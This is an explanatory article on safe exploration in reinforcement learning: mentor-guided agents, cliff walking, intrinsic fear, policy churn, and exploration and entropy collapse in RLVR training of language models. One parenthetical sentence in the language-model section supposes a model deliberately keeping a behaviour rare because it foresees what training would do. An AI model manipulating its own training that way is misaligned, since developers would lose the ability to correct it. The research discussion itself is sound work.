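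Cohen and colleagues describe another agent, designed by Kosoy, that takes an action in a state only if it has seen a mentor take it there. It loses only a finite amount of reward over its lifetime, as long as the mentor has some chance of choosing the best action in every state. This works only if the number of states is finite and the agent can fully observe them. Some designers instead let a human block dangerous actions, which interferes less with the agent. But Cohen and colleagues warn that a person may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and be unable to recognize the danger when an agent begins it.

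*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines how often an agent must consult a mentor to stay safe. In its model, the payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these chances. Small risks therefore accumulate. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has only about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds.

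Plaut and colleagues first prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking for help in a fixed share of rounds or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the agent can apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones, and the mentor's policy is simple enough that an agent could learn it if mistakes were harmless, the share of rounds in which it needs help falls towards zero. So does the amount by which its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe falls short of the mentor's. In follow-up work in 2025, they extended the approach to tasks with several steps, including some with irreversible actions.

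The kitchen robot therefore asks before it touches an unfamiliar appliance, but not before it opens a cupboard it has opened many times. The method depends on the robot's measure of similarity, so if the robot treats a lit burner as similar to a cold one, it will not ask before touching it.

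## Experiments with agents that learn action values

An agent without a mentor has to find the dangerous actions itself. Simulated tasks show how often it repeats them, and whether it does so because of random noise, a deliberate choice or a change in its value estimates.

### Falling off a known cliff

Cliff walking is a standard teaching example in which an agent keeps making a mistake even after it has correctly learned the mistake's value. The agent crosses a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten cells between these corners are a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, except that a step into the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The shortest route takes 13 steps, going up one row, along the edge of the cliff and down to the goal.

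A Q-learning agent and a SARSA agent both learn this task with epsilon-greedy exploration and an epsilon of 0.1. The Q-learning agent soon finds the shortest route, but over 500 episodes (attempts at the task) its average reward per episode settles at roughly −50. The SARSA agent learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid and averages roughly −25.

The Q-learning agent falls because of how it selects actions, not because its estimates are wrong. In the sixth column, at the edge of the cliff, stepping right is worth −7, because the goal is seven steps away. Stepping down is worth −113, because the agent loses 100 and then needs 13 steps from the start. Despite this gap of 106, the agent steps down 2.5% of the time, because epsilon-greedy chooses its random actions without regard to their values. Over the whole route this causes about one fall every three episodes, which accounts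 for most of the difference between −13 and −50. A Boltzmann agent with a temperature of 1 would step down there about once in 10⁴⁶ visits.

The two agents choose different routes because Q-learning updates from the highest action value in the next state, whereas SARSA updates from the value of the action the agent takes there. Q-learning therefore values a cell at the edge as if the agent would always move right from then on, which would be correct if the agent had stopped exploring. With SARSA, 2.5% of the targets include a fall, which lowers the value of each edge cell by about 0.025 × 106, or 2.7, and the value of the whole route by about 27. Walking one row higher adds only two steps, and the agent can then fall only after at least two random moves. The SARSA agent makes as many random moves as the Q-learning agent, but it makes most of them away from the edge, where they do little harm.

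A variant called Expected SARSA averages the values of all possible next actions, weighted by their probabilities, so every update includes the 2.5% risk of a fall, even when the agent doesn't take a random step. In simulations of this task, it did better than SARSA at a wide range of learning rates. If the designer gradually reduces epsilon to zero, Q-learning and SARSA both end up taking the shortest route without falling.

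At the cliff, the agent's estimate is right, but a random draw overrides it. A simulated agent can also take a bad action often because it overestimates the action's value. In another small task, going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left leads to a state with many actions, each of which gives a random reward with an average of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. Going left is always a mistake, and with an epsilon of 0.1, an agent with accurate estimates would go left 5% of the time. A Q-learning agent at first goes left much more often than right, and after long training it still goes left about 10% of the time. This happens because its updates use the highest of many noisy estimates, which is usually too high. Double Q-learning almost removes the error by keeping two sets of estimates, using one to pick an action and the other to value it.

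### Rewards behind a series of costly steps

Random exploration produces single bad steps easily but long series of them almost never. If an agent has K actions and can reach a reward only by taking k disfavoured actions in a row, the chance that epsilon-greedy does so in one attempt is

(ε / K)ᵏ

With two actions and an epsilon of 0.1, the chance that the agent chooses the lower-valued action ten times in a row is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. A completely random agent would do so once in 1,024 attempts on average. An agent that follows its current estimates more closely is therefore less likely to discover that they are wrong.

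Osband and colleagues built a task called deep-sea exploration around this difficulty. A diver starts in the top left corner of a grid with N rows and N columns. Every step takes the diver down one row and either left or right, so an episode lasts N steps. A chest in the bottom right corner holds either treasure, which gives a reward of +1, or a bomb, which gives −1, with equal probability. The diver reaches the chest only by moving right at every step. Each move right gives a reward of −0.01/N, and each move left gives 0. The agent also has to learn which of its two actions moves the diver right in each cell.

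An agent that only maximizes its expected reward never looks in the chest. The treasure and the bomb cancel out on average, so the trip has an expected return of −0.01, compared with 0 for staying on the left. A myopic agent, which also values information but only from its next step, does no better, because once it has learned the controls in the starting cell, a step to the right reduces its reward and gives it no immediate information.

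Optimistic agents find the chest because they assume it holds treasure until they have seen otherwise, so they go right wherever they know how. An agent that draws one plausible set of action values before each episode does the same in about half of its episodes, when the values it draws include treasure. The table shows the results of Osband and colleagues' formulas for three grid sizes. The figures for random exploration are based on an agent that goes right half the time. This favors random exploration, because the penalty for going right makes the agent slightly less likely to do so.

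| Exploration method | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest possible, on average | 5.5 episodes | 10.5 episodes | 25.5 episodes |
| Optimistic | at most 10 | at most 20 | at most 50 |
| Randomly drawn values, on average | at most 20 | at most 40 | at most 100 |
| Random steps, on average | about 1,000 | about 1 million | about 10¹⁵ |
| Expected reward only | never | never | never |

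Drawing values from an exact posterior is too expensive in most tasks, so Osband and colleagues approximate it with what they call randomized value functions. Before each episode, the agent goes through these steps:

1. It takes all the transitions it has recorded and adds a random number to each reward.
2. It fits action values to the altered data, starting from a random guess and working backwards from the end of the episode.
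3. It follows the highest of these values for the whole episode and records what happens.

When an agent stores its values in a table, the variance of an action's estimate shrinks as the agent tries the action more often, following the same formula as the posterior variance in Thompson sampling. In the experiments with N = 10, the estimate's standard deviation was 2 for an untried action and would be 0.2 after 99 tries. The agent therefore gradually stops choosing actions that keep turning out badly.

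Step 2 makes this exploration "deep", because a high random value in the bottom right corner raises the value of the cell before it, and so on back to the start. Step 3 matters too, because an agent that drew new values after every step could turn back halfway. Osband and colleagues note that a method from 1998 does not explore deeply because it redraws values at every step.

In the ten-by-ten task, the method lost less reward than UCRL2, an established algorithm based on confidence bounds, but more than PSRL, which draws a complete model of the environment from the posterior. Osband and colleagues had sped up all three for the comparison. They then replaced the table with a weighted sum of features, which lets an agent generalize between cells, and measured how many episodes it took for the average loss per episode to fall below 0.5. This number grew roughly with the square of N, so doubling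 the depth of the sea made learning take about four times as long. With random steps, doubling the depth squares the waiting time.

The results depended on how much noise the designers added. In one test, N was 20 and the rewards had a standard deviation of 1. When the added noise was smaller than this, some agents settled too early and never opened the chest, much like agents that abandon a good action after a bad first result. Too much noise slowed learning but did not prevent it. Bootstrapping, in which the agent fits its values to a random resample of its own data, worked about as well as the best noise setting and did not require the designer to know how variable the rewards were.

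Refitting neural networks from scratch before every episode would take too long, so Osband and colleagues trained several networks in parallel on differently resampled data. Each network's output included the output of a second network with fixed random weights, which kept the predictions different where there was little data. On a grid of depth 25, a few networks were enough for deep exploration, and using more than about 20 brought little benefit.

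In these experiments, an agent deliberately takes steps with a negative expected return, but only a slightly negative one. The penalties for the whole trip total 0.01, against a possible gain of 1 in every later episode. If the penalties totaled 0.9 instead, an agent that found treasure would gain only 0.1 per episode. Since there is treasure only half the time, the first trip would be worthwhile only if more than 18 episodes followed. An agent that draws its values at random does not consider how many episodes remain, so it would make the trip whenever the values it drew implied there was treasure, even in its last episode.

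### Forgetting why an action was bad

An agent that stores its values in a table keeps its estimate for an action unchanged until it tries that action again. In a neural network, all estimates depend on the same weights, so learning about one action can change the estimate for another that the agent has not tried for a long time.

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, found that a deep Q-network (DQN) can return to a disaster it had learned to avoid. A DQN combines Q-learning with a neural network, which it trains on small random batches from a buffer of past experience. As the agent gets better at avoiding a disaster, the disaster becomes rare in these batches. The network's estimate of the value of the action that caused it can then drift upwards until the agent tries that action again.

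Suppose the kitchen robot burned itself 30 times before it learned to avoid the stove, and its buffer holds the last 1,000 mornings. After 1,000 mornings at the cupboard, the buffer contains no burns. A larger buffer only delays the problem. If the robot kept all its experience for 100,000 mornings, burns would make up 0.03% of it, and a batch of 32 would include a burn about once every hundred updates. Lipton and colleagues argue that a very large negative reward does not help either, because it disappears from the buffer with the experience it belongs to.

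They designed a simple game, Adventure Seeker, to show the effect. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves 0.01 to the left or right each turn, with some added noise. The reward each turn equals the position, so it is greatest high up on the right, but a player who goes past either end falls off and the episode ends. From the middle, a player who always goes right falls after about 50 turns with a total reward of about 37. A player who stops at 0.9 collects that much in about the same time and then keeps collecting more.

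A DQN quickly learned to stay on the hill. But with further training it began always moving right, because higher positions had always brought higher rewards, and it fell off again. In Cart-Pole, a classic task in which the agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright, DQNs kept failing, eventually at a constant rate per turn, although a perfect solution exists.

The agents in these experiments also used epsilon-greedy exploration, so random steps may have caused some of the failures. But they are unlikely to explain the collapse in Adventure Seeker. A player at 0.9 is about ten steps from the edge, and an occasional random step does not take it over the edge if the network corrects for it on the next step.

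Lipton and colleagues' remedy, intrinsic fear, is a second network that estimates the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps. They call this number the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the agent stores the states just before it in a danger buffer, which it never empties, and it stores earlier states in a safe buffer. The fear network trains on equal numbers from both. Its output lowers the target for the action values:

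target = reward + highest action value in the next state − λ × estimated danger of the next state

The fear factor λ was 40 in Adventure Seeker, so a next state with an estimated danger of 50% lowered the target by 20, compared with a reward of at most 1 per turn.

With this penalty and a fear radius of 5, all the agents in Adventure Seeker stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, agents with a short radius sometimes survived for millions of steps and sometimes kept failing. In the failing runs, the fear network reacted only in the last five moves before a failure, when it was too late to keep the pole up. A radius of 20 gave the agent earlier warning. Lipton and colleagues also tried training the ordinary network on catastrophes more often, but this did no better than a plain DQN.

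The results on Atari games were less uniform. Lipton and colleagues counted every lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, agents with intrinsic fear lost fewer lives and scored higher. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, agents with intrinsic fear learned quickly, while a plain DQN scored nothing in a few thousand episodes. In Seaquest, a diving game, they scored higher but lost lives about as often as before. Lipton and colleagues suggest that these agents may have found a strategy where the extra points were worth losing a life.

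A theorem in the same paper limits how much the fear penalty can lower the average reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear network is accurate and the best policy spends at most a share p of its time in danger states, the reduction is at most λ × p, where λ is the fear factor. With a fear factor of 0.5 and a share of 1%, that is at most 0.005 per step. The guarantee becomes weak if the best policy stays close to danger, as in cliff walking, where nearly all of the shortest route runs beside the cliff.

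A fear network can also exaggerate the danger. Suppose the kitchen robot's burner is on one morning in twenty, and the robot spent half of its safe mornings at the stove. Then all the states in its danger buffer and half of those in its safe buffer are at the stove. Because the network trains on equal numbers from both buffers, it estimates the probability that reaching for the stove is dangerous at about 67%, when the true figure is 5%. With a fear factor of 1, the penalty is 0.67, more than the stove's real advantage of 0.4, so the robot would switch to the cupboard. It would no longer forget its burns, but it would keep avoiding the stove even though the stove is the better choice.

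### When the highest-valued action keeps changing

Forgetting takes many updates, but a single update can change how an agent ranks its actions. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) compared a network's values before and after one update and counted the states in which a different action had become the highest-valued. On Atari games, during learning, this happened in an average of about 9% of states for DoubleDQN, a DQN that uses double Q-learning, and about 6% for R2D2, a much larger agent with a memory.

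Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of the inventors of DQN, how many updates it would take for the highest-valued action to change in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000, but the correct answer is about one. A DQN makes about 10 million updates in a full training run, so the top action in an average state changes about a million times. In a small game called Catch, exact calculation with a table needed only 0.09 changes per state in total to reach the best policy.

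Most of these changes do not improve the agent. In Pong, the top action still changed in about 5% of states per update after performance had stopped improving. Schaul and colleagues tested several possible causes. Churn stayed high when they trained on a fixed set of data and when they also used fixed targets. It dropped sharply when they froze every layer of the network except the last, so that the values became a weighted sum of fixed features. They attribute churn to deep networks' combination of noisy updates and weights that affect all states and actions at once.

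These changes make an agent try different actions even if it never acts at random. To find out how much this matters, Schaul and colleagues trained DoubleDQN agents on 15 Atari games in four versions:

- The standard agent used an epsilon of 0.01.
- A second agent used an epsilon of zero after the first 2% of training.
- A third kept the epsilon of 0.01 but chose its actions with an older copy of its network, which it replaced only every 120,000 frames. At one update per 16 frames, its values stayed the same for 7,500 updates at a time.
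- The fourth combined an epsilon of zero with the older copy.

The second agent, which took no random actions, still performed well in many of the games. The third agent, which kept random actions but lacked churn, sometimes did worse than the standard one. Without either source of exploration, performance collapsed in most games. Churn therefore provided enough exploration in many cases, and researchers who attributed a DQN's exploration to random actions had probably overestimated their effect. Each version was run only three times per game, so small differences between versions in a single game mean little.

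The agents had much more churn than they needed. Schaul and colleagues also varied how often an agent replaced the copy of the network that it used to choose actions. Replacing the copy at least once every 1,000 updates or so gave most of the benefit, although some games gained from more frequent changes.

Churn matters less for an action with a strongly negative value than these figures suggest, because the top action changes most easily when two actions have almost the same value. Suppose two cupboards are both worth 10, the robot's estimates are 0 and 0.01, and each update moves one estimate a tenth of the way to 10. If the robot updates the lower estimate first and then alternates, the top action changes after every update, even though the cupboards are equally good. A small error of this kind would not close a gap of 11.

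Experiments with the game Catch, in which the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball, support this. Researchers can calculate exactly in which states the choice of action matters. The appendix to *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* reports 1,000 runs. Well after the agents had learned the game, most changes in the highest-valued action occurred while the ball was still high up and several actions were equally good. In states where a wrong move would lose the ball, the highest-valued action changed less and less often.

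The results in Atari games are less clear, because most changes were between actions with different effects. However, an algorithm that artificially widens the value gap between the best action and the rest substantially reduced churn, which again suggests that large gaps limit it. Schaul and colleagues expect churn to favour actions that are close to the best, which they say may help in games with deadly actions. Suppose one of 18 actions would end the game at any moment. An agent with an epsilon of 0.01 would have a 43% chance of taking that action at random within 1,000 decisions, even if it valued the action correctly. Favouring actions close to the best is a disadvantage when an agent is stuck and only an action that looks bad would free it.

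Exploration rules from bandit theory can make an agent take an action that it currently values less than another, whereas churn and forgetting change the values themselves. A DQN with an epsilon of zero always takes the action with the highest estimate. If it returns to an action it once valued at −10, noise in the learning process has raised its estimate of that action or lowered its estimates of the others. Switching off random actions therefore doesn't guarantee that a learning agent will stay away from a danger, although it does for a greedy agent that stores its values in a table.

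Schaul and colleagues left open how far this applies to agents that store probabilities. They thought such agents might change much less from one update to the next, because their probabilities move more smoothly, but one preliminary result hinted at high churn in some agents that learn both values and a policy.

### Counting failures during learning

An agent's final policy does not show how much damage the agent did while learning. In cliff walking, when the random steps are switched off after training, the Q-learning agent reaches the goal in 13 steps and never falls, which looks better than SARSA. But during training, at the rates the two agents settle at, the Q-learning agent falls about 170 times in 500 episodes and the SARSA agent about 15 times. The SARSA agent cannot avoid these falls, because it starts next to the cliff and 2.5% of its first steps go into the cliff. Benchmarks for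 safe exploration, such as OpenAI's Safety Gym, therefore record safety violations separately from the reward for the task.

The number of failures depends on how the designer defines failure. Lipton and colleagues describe several definitions from earlier research. Hans and colleagues (2008) count any outcome below a fixed threshold as a fatality. They add a function that recognizes unsafe states and a backup policy that steers away from them, but their method works only with tables. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) count a state as fatal if the agent cannot return from it to its starting state. Under their definition, a burn to a robot's gripper is not fatal if the robot can still return to its starting place, even though a threshold of −5 would make every burn a fatality.

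In Heger's (1994) version of Q-learning, the agent maximizes its worst possible outcome instead of its average outcome. The kitchen robot's worst outcome is −10 with the stove and +1 with the cupboard, so it would use the cupboard even if the burner were on only one morning in a thousand. Such an agent has few accidents, but it permanently gives up the stove's higher average outcome.

Intrinsic fear reduces repeated failures but not the first ones, because the fear network has to be trained on examples of catastrophes. The agents in Adventure Seeker fell up to 14 times before they stopped falling. That is negligible in a video game, but if each fall broke a robot, it would mean losing up to 14 robots. Designers could avoid these early failures only by supplying the examples from elsewhere, such as a simulation.

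*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) also models a learning signal on biological fear. It describes how an agent can recall earlier encounters to estimate how much fear a situation calls for, and how the brain's frontal lobe can inhibit fear. Lipton and colleagues' fear network has no counterpart to this inhibition. Its estimate for a state can fall only if the agent visits that state again without coming to harm, and the penalty makes such visits less likely.

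## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

A deep Q-network can return to a dangerous action because noise in training raises its estimate of that action's value. Most language models trained by reinforcement learning assign probabilities to actions and explore by sampling from them. They don't estimate each action's value, so they cannot make this mistake.

### Sampling as exploration

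A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities, as it does for a gradient bandit. The sampling software then draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the model is the policy.

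Most of the research concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For each prompt, the model writes several complete answers, called rollouts. A program checks each one, for instance by comparing it with a known solution or running its code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Designers usually don't add epsilon-greedy exploration or a bonus for uncertainty. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes temperature sampling as a common, simple way to encourage exploration.

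Suppose a language model controls the kitchen robot and has just written "I will take the pan from the". For the next word, the model gives "cupboard" a probability of 60%, "drawer" 25%, "rack" 11%, "sink" 3% and "stove" 1%. At a temperature of 1, it sends the robot to the stove once in a hundred tries on average. At a temperature of 0.6, the chance drops to 0.08%, or about one in 1,200.

Neither setting brings the chance to zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that a full softmax gives some probability to every token, and therefore to every finite text. But many systems remove unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.95, the robot's model keeps "cupboard", "drawer" and "rack", which together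 have 96%, so the chance of sampling "stove" is exactly zero. The model can produce "stove" again only if training on other text happens to raise its score.

The probability that a language model produces a specific text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. The probability of a longer behaviour is the sum of these products over all the wordings that count as that behaviour. A specific 50-token text has a probability of about 1 in 10 million even if each token has a probability of 72%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls this decline in probability with length the "Multiplicative Barrier".

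As with any policy-based agent, a low probability need not mean that the action is bad. "Stove" may have 1% because people rarely write it in that sentence, because "hob" and "cooker" take up part of the probability, because training rewarded "cupboard", or because training penalized "stove". Only the last of these resembles a strongly negative value. Some methods, such as PPO, do train a second network to predict the reward from the text so far, but they use it to calculate updates and still sample from the policy. The experiments on mathematics and code therefore test whether training reaches rare behaviour, which is a different matter from behaviour that the model expects to go badly. (A model could also keep a behaviour rare on purpose, if it foresaw what training would do with it.)

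### How many rollouts it takes

Take a training run with 512 prompts per step, 16 samples per prompt and 1,000 steps. That makes 8,192,000 rollouts. If a behaviour has probability p in each rollout, the chance that it appears at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^8,192,000

| Probability per rollout | Expected appearances | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 8.2 | 99.97% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.82 | 56% |
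| 1 in 100 million | 0.082 | 8% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0082 | 0.8% |

These figures assume that the probability is the same for every prompt and stays fixed during training. If only one prompt in a hundred gives the model an occasion for the behaviour, only about 82,000 rollouts could contain it. A solution to one particular problem has even fewer chances to appear. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 7,500 problems, sampling each one 8 times per pass for about 20 passes, or roughly 160 attempts per problem. A solution with a probability of 1 in 1,000 per attempt would have a 15% chance of appearing at least once.

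The effect of sampling an action once depends on the rewards of the other answers to the same prompt. GRPO, a widely used policy gradient method, calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one of 16 answers succeeds, its advantage is +3.9, and each failure gets −0.26. The update raises the probability of every token in the successful answer, including tokens that had nothing to do with the success.

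A rare behaviour is much easier to reinforce when it is spread over many moderately likely tokens than when it depends on a single improbable one. Suppose an update makes each of the behaviour's tokens 10% more likely. If the behaviour depends on one unlikely token, its probability rises from 1 in 10 million to 1.1 in 10 million, and at 8,192 rollouts per step it will still take about 1,100 steps to appear again. If it consists of 50 tokens at 72% each, which is similarly unlikely overall, its probability rises by a factor of 1.1⁵⁰, or 117. It will then appear again in about ten steps, and its probability can grow quickly from there.

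If all 16 answers fail, they get the same reward, and every advantage is zero. *POPE* (2026) notes that the model then learns nothing from the problem, however long training runs, while it keeps improving on easier ones. Updates can also make a rare correct answer rarer before it is ever sampled. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives an idealized model with two kinds of answer, in which training on a limited number of samples can settle on the wrong kind before sampling the right one.

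### Whether training gets beyond the starting model

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) leads a model to solutions that it almost never sampled before training. They usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem with probability p per attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of solving it at least once in k attempts. If p is 1%, that chance is 1% for one attempt and 92% for 256.

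Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared starting models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, LLaMA-3.1-8B and several others on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

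With that many attempts, a model may get some answers right by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school problems in the GSM8K set that the models had solved. The starting model had solved 25 of them and had produced at least one valid derivation for 24.

In one of Yue and colleagues' own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Drawing 32 samples per prompt instead of 8 helped only a little. They conclude that the starting model limits what RLVR can achieve. However, their evidence that the trained model's answers were already likely under the starting model is thin, because it comes from two problems with 16 answers each.

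Liu, Diao and colleagues argued the opposite in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual, with several measures to sustain exploration, and reported that this expanded the range of problems it could solve. They argued that RLVR adds little only in domains where the starting model was already well trained.

Wu and colleagues, four of whom had worked on ProRL, then compared ProRL with its starting model question by question. They allowed up to 8,192 attempts per question in mathematics and up to 16,384 on some other tasks. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. Seven other trained models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, also lost more questions than they gained, some by very few.

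On a few tasks, including one type of graph colouring, ProRL stayed ahead of the starting model at every number of attempts. Wu and colleagues suggest that the starting model could already do the individual steps but rarely combined them all. They also found that it often wrote answers in a format the checking program did not accept, whereas ProRL had trained on this family of tasks. They adjusted for the format, so their comparison favours the starting model more than ProRL's original scores did.

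A model that fails a question 8,192 times in a row may still be able to solve it. The 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 0.037%, or about 1 in 2,700, and a long training run could easily sample a success at that rate. Pass@k results also depend on the sampling settings. Yue et al., Wu et al. and Chen et al. all tested models at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which gives zero probability to many tokens that training at a temperature of 1 without truncation could sample.

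An explanation from Chen and colleagues partly reconciles the two sides. If a model solves a problem in one of eight rollouts, its success rate is probably around 1/8, and its pass@256 is already practically 100%. More training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it keeps concentrating probability on the answers that are already most likely. Pass@256 can improve only on problems with no success in eight tries, and GRPO gets no training signal from those.

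Chen and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. During ordinary training, some problems that the starting model had failed 256 times became solvable, but more became unsolvable. Some of these changes could be due to chance. A problem with a true success rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 77% chance of showing no success in 256 attempts, and retesting the untrained model would show at least one success 23% of the time. The results of a second experiment are harder to explain by chance. When the model was updated only on problems with no success in eight attempts, its pass@256 rose above the starting model's on two difficult benchmarks, while training on all problems lowered it.

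They then built a training method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), that gives most weight to such problems. The table compares models before and after training. The first two rows come from Wu and colleagues and the rest from Chen and colleagues.

| Task | Training | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | ProRL | 12% → 96% | 100% → 100% (2,048 attempts) |
| Counting animals' legs | ProRL | 4% → 28% | 40% → 30% (1,024 attempts) |
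| MATH-500 | GRPO | 64.5% → 77.5% | 96.2% → 93.0% (256 attempts) |
| AIME 2025 | GRPO | 7.4% → 10.8% | 53.3% → 46.7% (256 attempts) |
| AIME 2025 | BBG | 7.4% → 9.9% | 53.3% → 63.3% (256 attempts) |

AIME, a competition for school students, has 30 problems a year, so the gain in the last row is three problems. On the larger OlympiadBench, BBG only matched the starting model's 78.5%.

All of these models are small by current standards, but *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports on reinforcement learning with a trillion-parameter model. The model's pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while its pass@1 kept rising. This pattern fits the idea that training first brings new solutions within reach, then spends a longer period making the model more reliable at what it can already do.

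When a model starts with no successes, changing the training problems seems to help more than changing the algorithm. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested several methods designed for this situation on a simple graph search task, and all of them failed. Mixing easier versions of the task into the training problems worked without any change to the algorithm.

Training on shorter problems can make a long solution likely enough for the model to find. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 20% of the time. The probability of getting the whole solution right is about 1 in 10 million. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate for each step to 60%, that probability becomes 0.6%, and the model will find the solution in an ordinary run without ever having to sample it at the original odds. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning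 Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gets a similar effect by giving the model small hints from a teacher on problems just beyond its reach. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that, under suitable training, models can suddenly master families of synthetic coding problems.

Imitation can also add solutions. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning outperformed its starting version at every number of attempts. Wu and colleagues trained two copies of a model on the same problems, one by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning. The imitation-trained copy solved 66.9% of the Minerva benchmark within 256 attempts, compared with 55.2% for the other copy, which solved more on the first attempt.

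### Entropy collapse

As RLVR continues, models usually explore less. Researchers track this with entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the possible next tokens:

entropy = −[sum of p × ln p over all tokens]

The entropy of a choice between two tokens is 0.69 when they are equally likely and 0.06 when their probabilities are 99% and 1%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training a search agent, describes a run in which average entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 within 250 steps. If every choice were between two tokens, the probability of the less likely one would have fallen from about 4.7% to 1.3%. A behaviour that requires five of these unlikely choices would then have become several hundred times rarer.

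*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui et al., 2025) studies this decline. According to the summary of its results in *R^3* (2026), entropy collapses early in training and performance then stops improving. *PEAR* (2025) reports the main cause as updates that reward tokens that already had a high probability. For example, if a token rises from 90% to 95% at the expense of its only alternative, entropy drops from 0.33 to 0.20. If the alternative is rewarded instead and rises from 10% to 15%, entropy increases from 0.33 to 0.42.

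Entropy can collapse even when every correct answer gets the same reward. Suppose a model solves a problem by one correct method 20% of the time and by another 2% of the time, and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. It samples the first method ten times as often as the second, so training reinforces the first ten times as much. If the three responses are treated as actions of a gradient bandit trained with average updates, the first method has a probability of 88% and the second 1.7% when the model reaches 90% accuracy. At 99% accuracy, the second method has fallen to 0.6%, even though it was rewarded every time the model used it.

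*Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (2026) argues that GRPO reduces entropy most at branching tokens, where the model chooses between approaches, because these tokens determine whether the answer is correct. They also matter most for exploration. Tokens that affect only style keep their variety for longer.

One remedy for entropy collapse is to let unlikely tokens gain probability faster. PPO and GRPO stop pushing a rewarded token upwards once its probability exceeds 1 + ε times what it was when the model sampled it (this ε is unrelated to epsilon-greedy). With ε = 0.2, a token at 60% can rise to 72% in one round of updates, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. A training method called DAPO raises the upper limit so that rare tokens can grow faster, a change called Clip-Higher. *PAEC* (2026) lists other remedies, such as adding a reward for entropy and, in Cui and colleagues' approach,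 restraining updates on the tokens that contribute most to the collapse. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) warns that overcorrecting by training only on high-entropy tokens risks the opposite problem, an "entropy explosion".

Clip-Higher does not raise the probability of a token that the model never samples, because it only changes how far a rewarded token's probability can rise. If the training software calculates entropy over the whole vocabulary, a reward for entropy raises the scores of unlikely tokens whether or not the model samples them, although the effect on a very rare token is tiny.

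High entropy also doesn't guarantee that a model tries different solutions. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL had higher average token entropy than its starting model (0.52 against 0.44), but its final answers had about half the entropy (0.66 against 1.30). That is roughly the difference between spreading answers evenly over two results and over almost four. Similarly, when Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's, it still solved fewer problems than the starting model when both had many attempts at each.

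### What negative reward does to the other options

When a penalty lowers a token's probability, the other tokens together gain the probability it loses, but in unequal amounts. The policy-gradient update raises each of their scores in proportion to that token's probability.

Suppose the robot's model now gives "cupboard" 60%, "drawer" 39% and "stove" 1%. Suppose also that the learning rate times the size of the penalty is 1, which is unrealistically large but makes the effect visible. If the model samples "cupboard" and gets the penalty, "cupboard" falls to 41%, "drawer" rises to 58% and "stove" rises only to 1.02%. If it samples "drawer" and gets the penalty, "cupboard" rises to 83% and "stove" falls to 0.77%. Penalizing one common option therefore mostly raises the probability of the other common one. With smaller updates, the rises and falls in the probability of "stove" nearly cancel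 over many samples.

A penalty on the rare option itself sharply reduces its probability. If 15 of 16 rollouts go to the cupboard and succeed, and one goes to the stove and fails, GRPO gives the failure an advantage of −3.9. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a separate score for each word, that one failure cuts the probability of "stove" from 1% to about 0.5%. This is the hot stove effect again, and the model stores no visit count to show that the low probability rests on a single trial.

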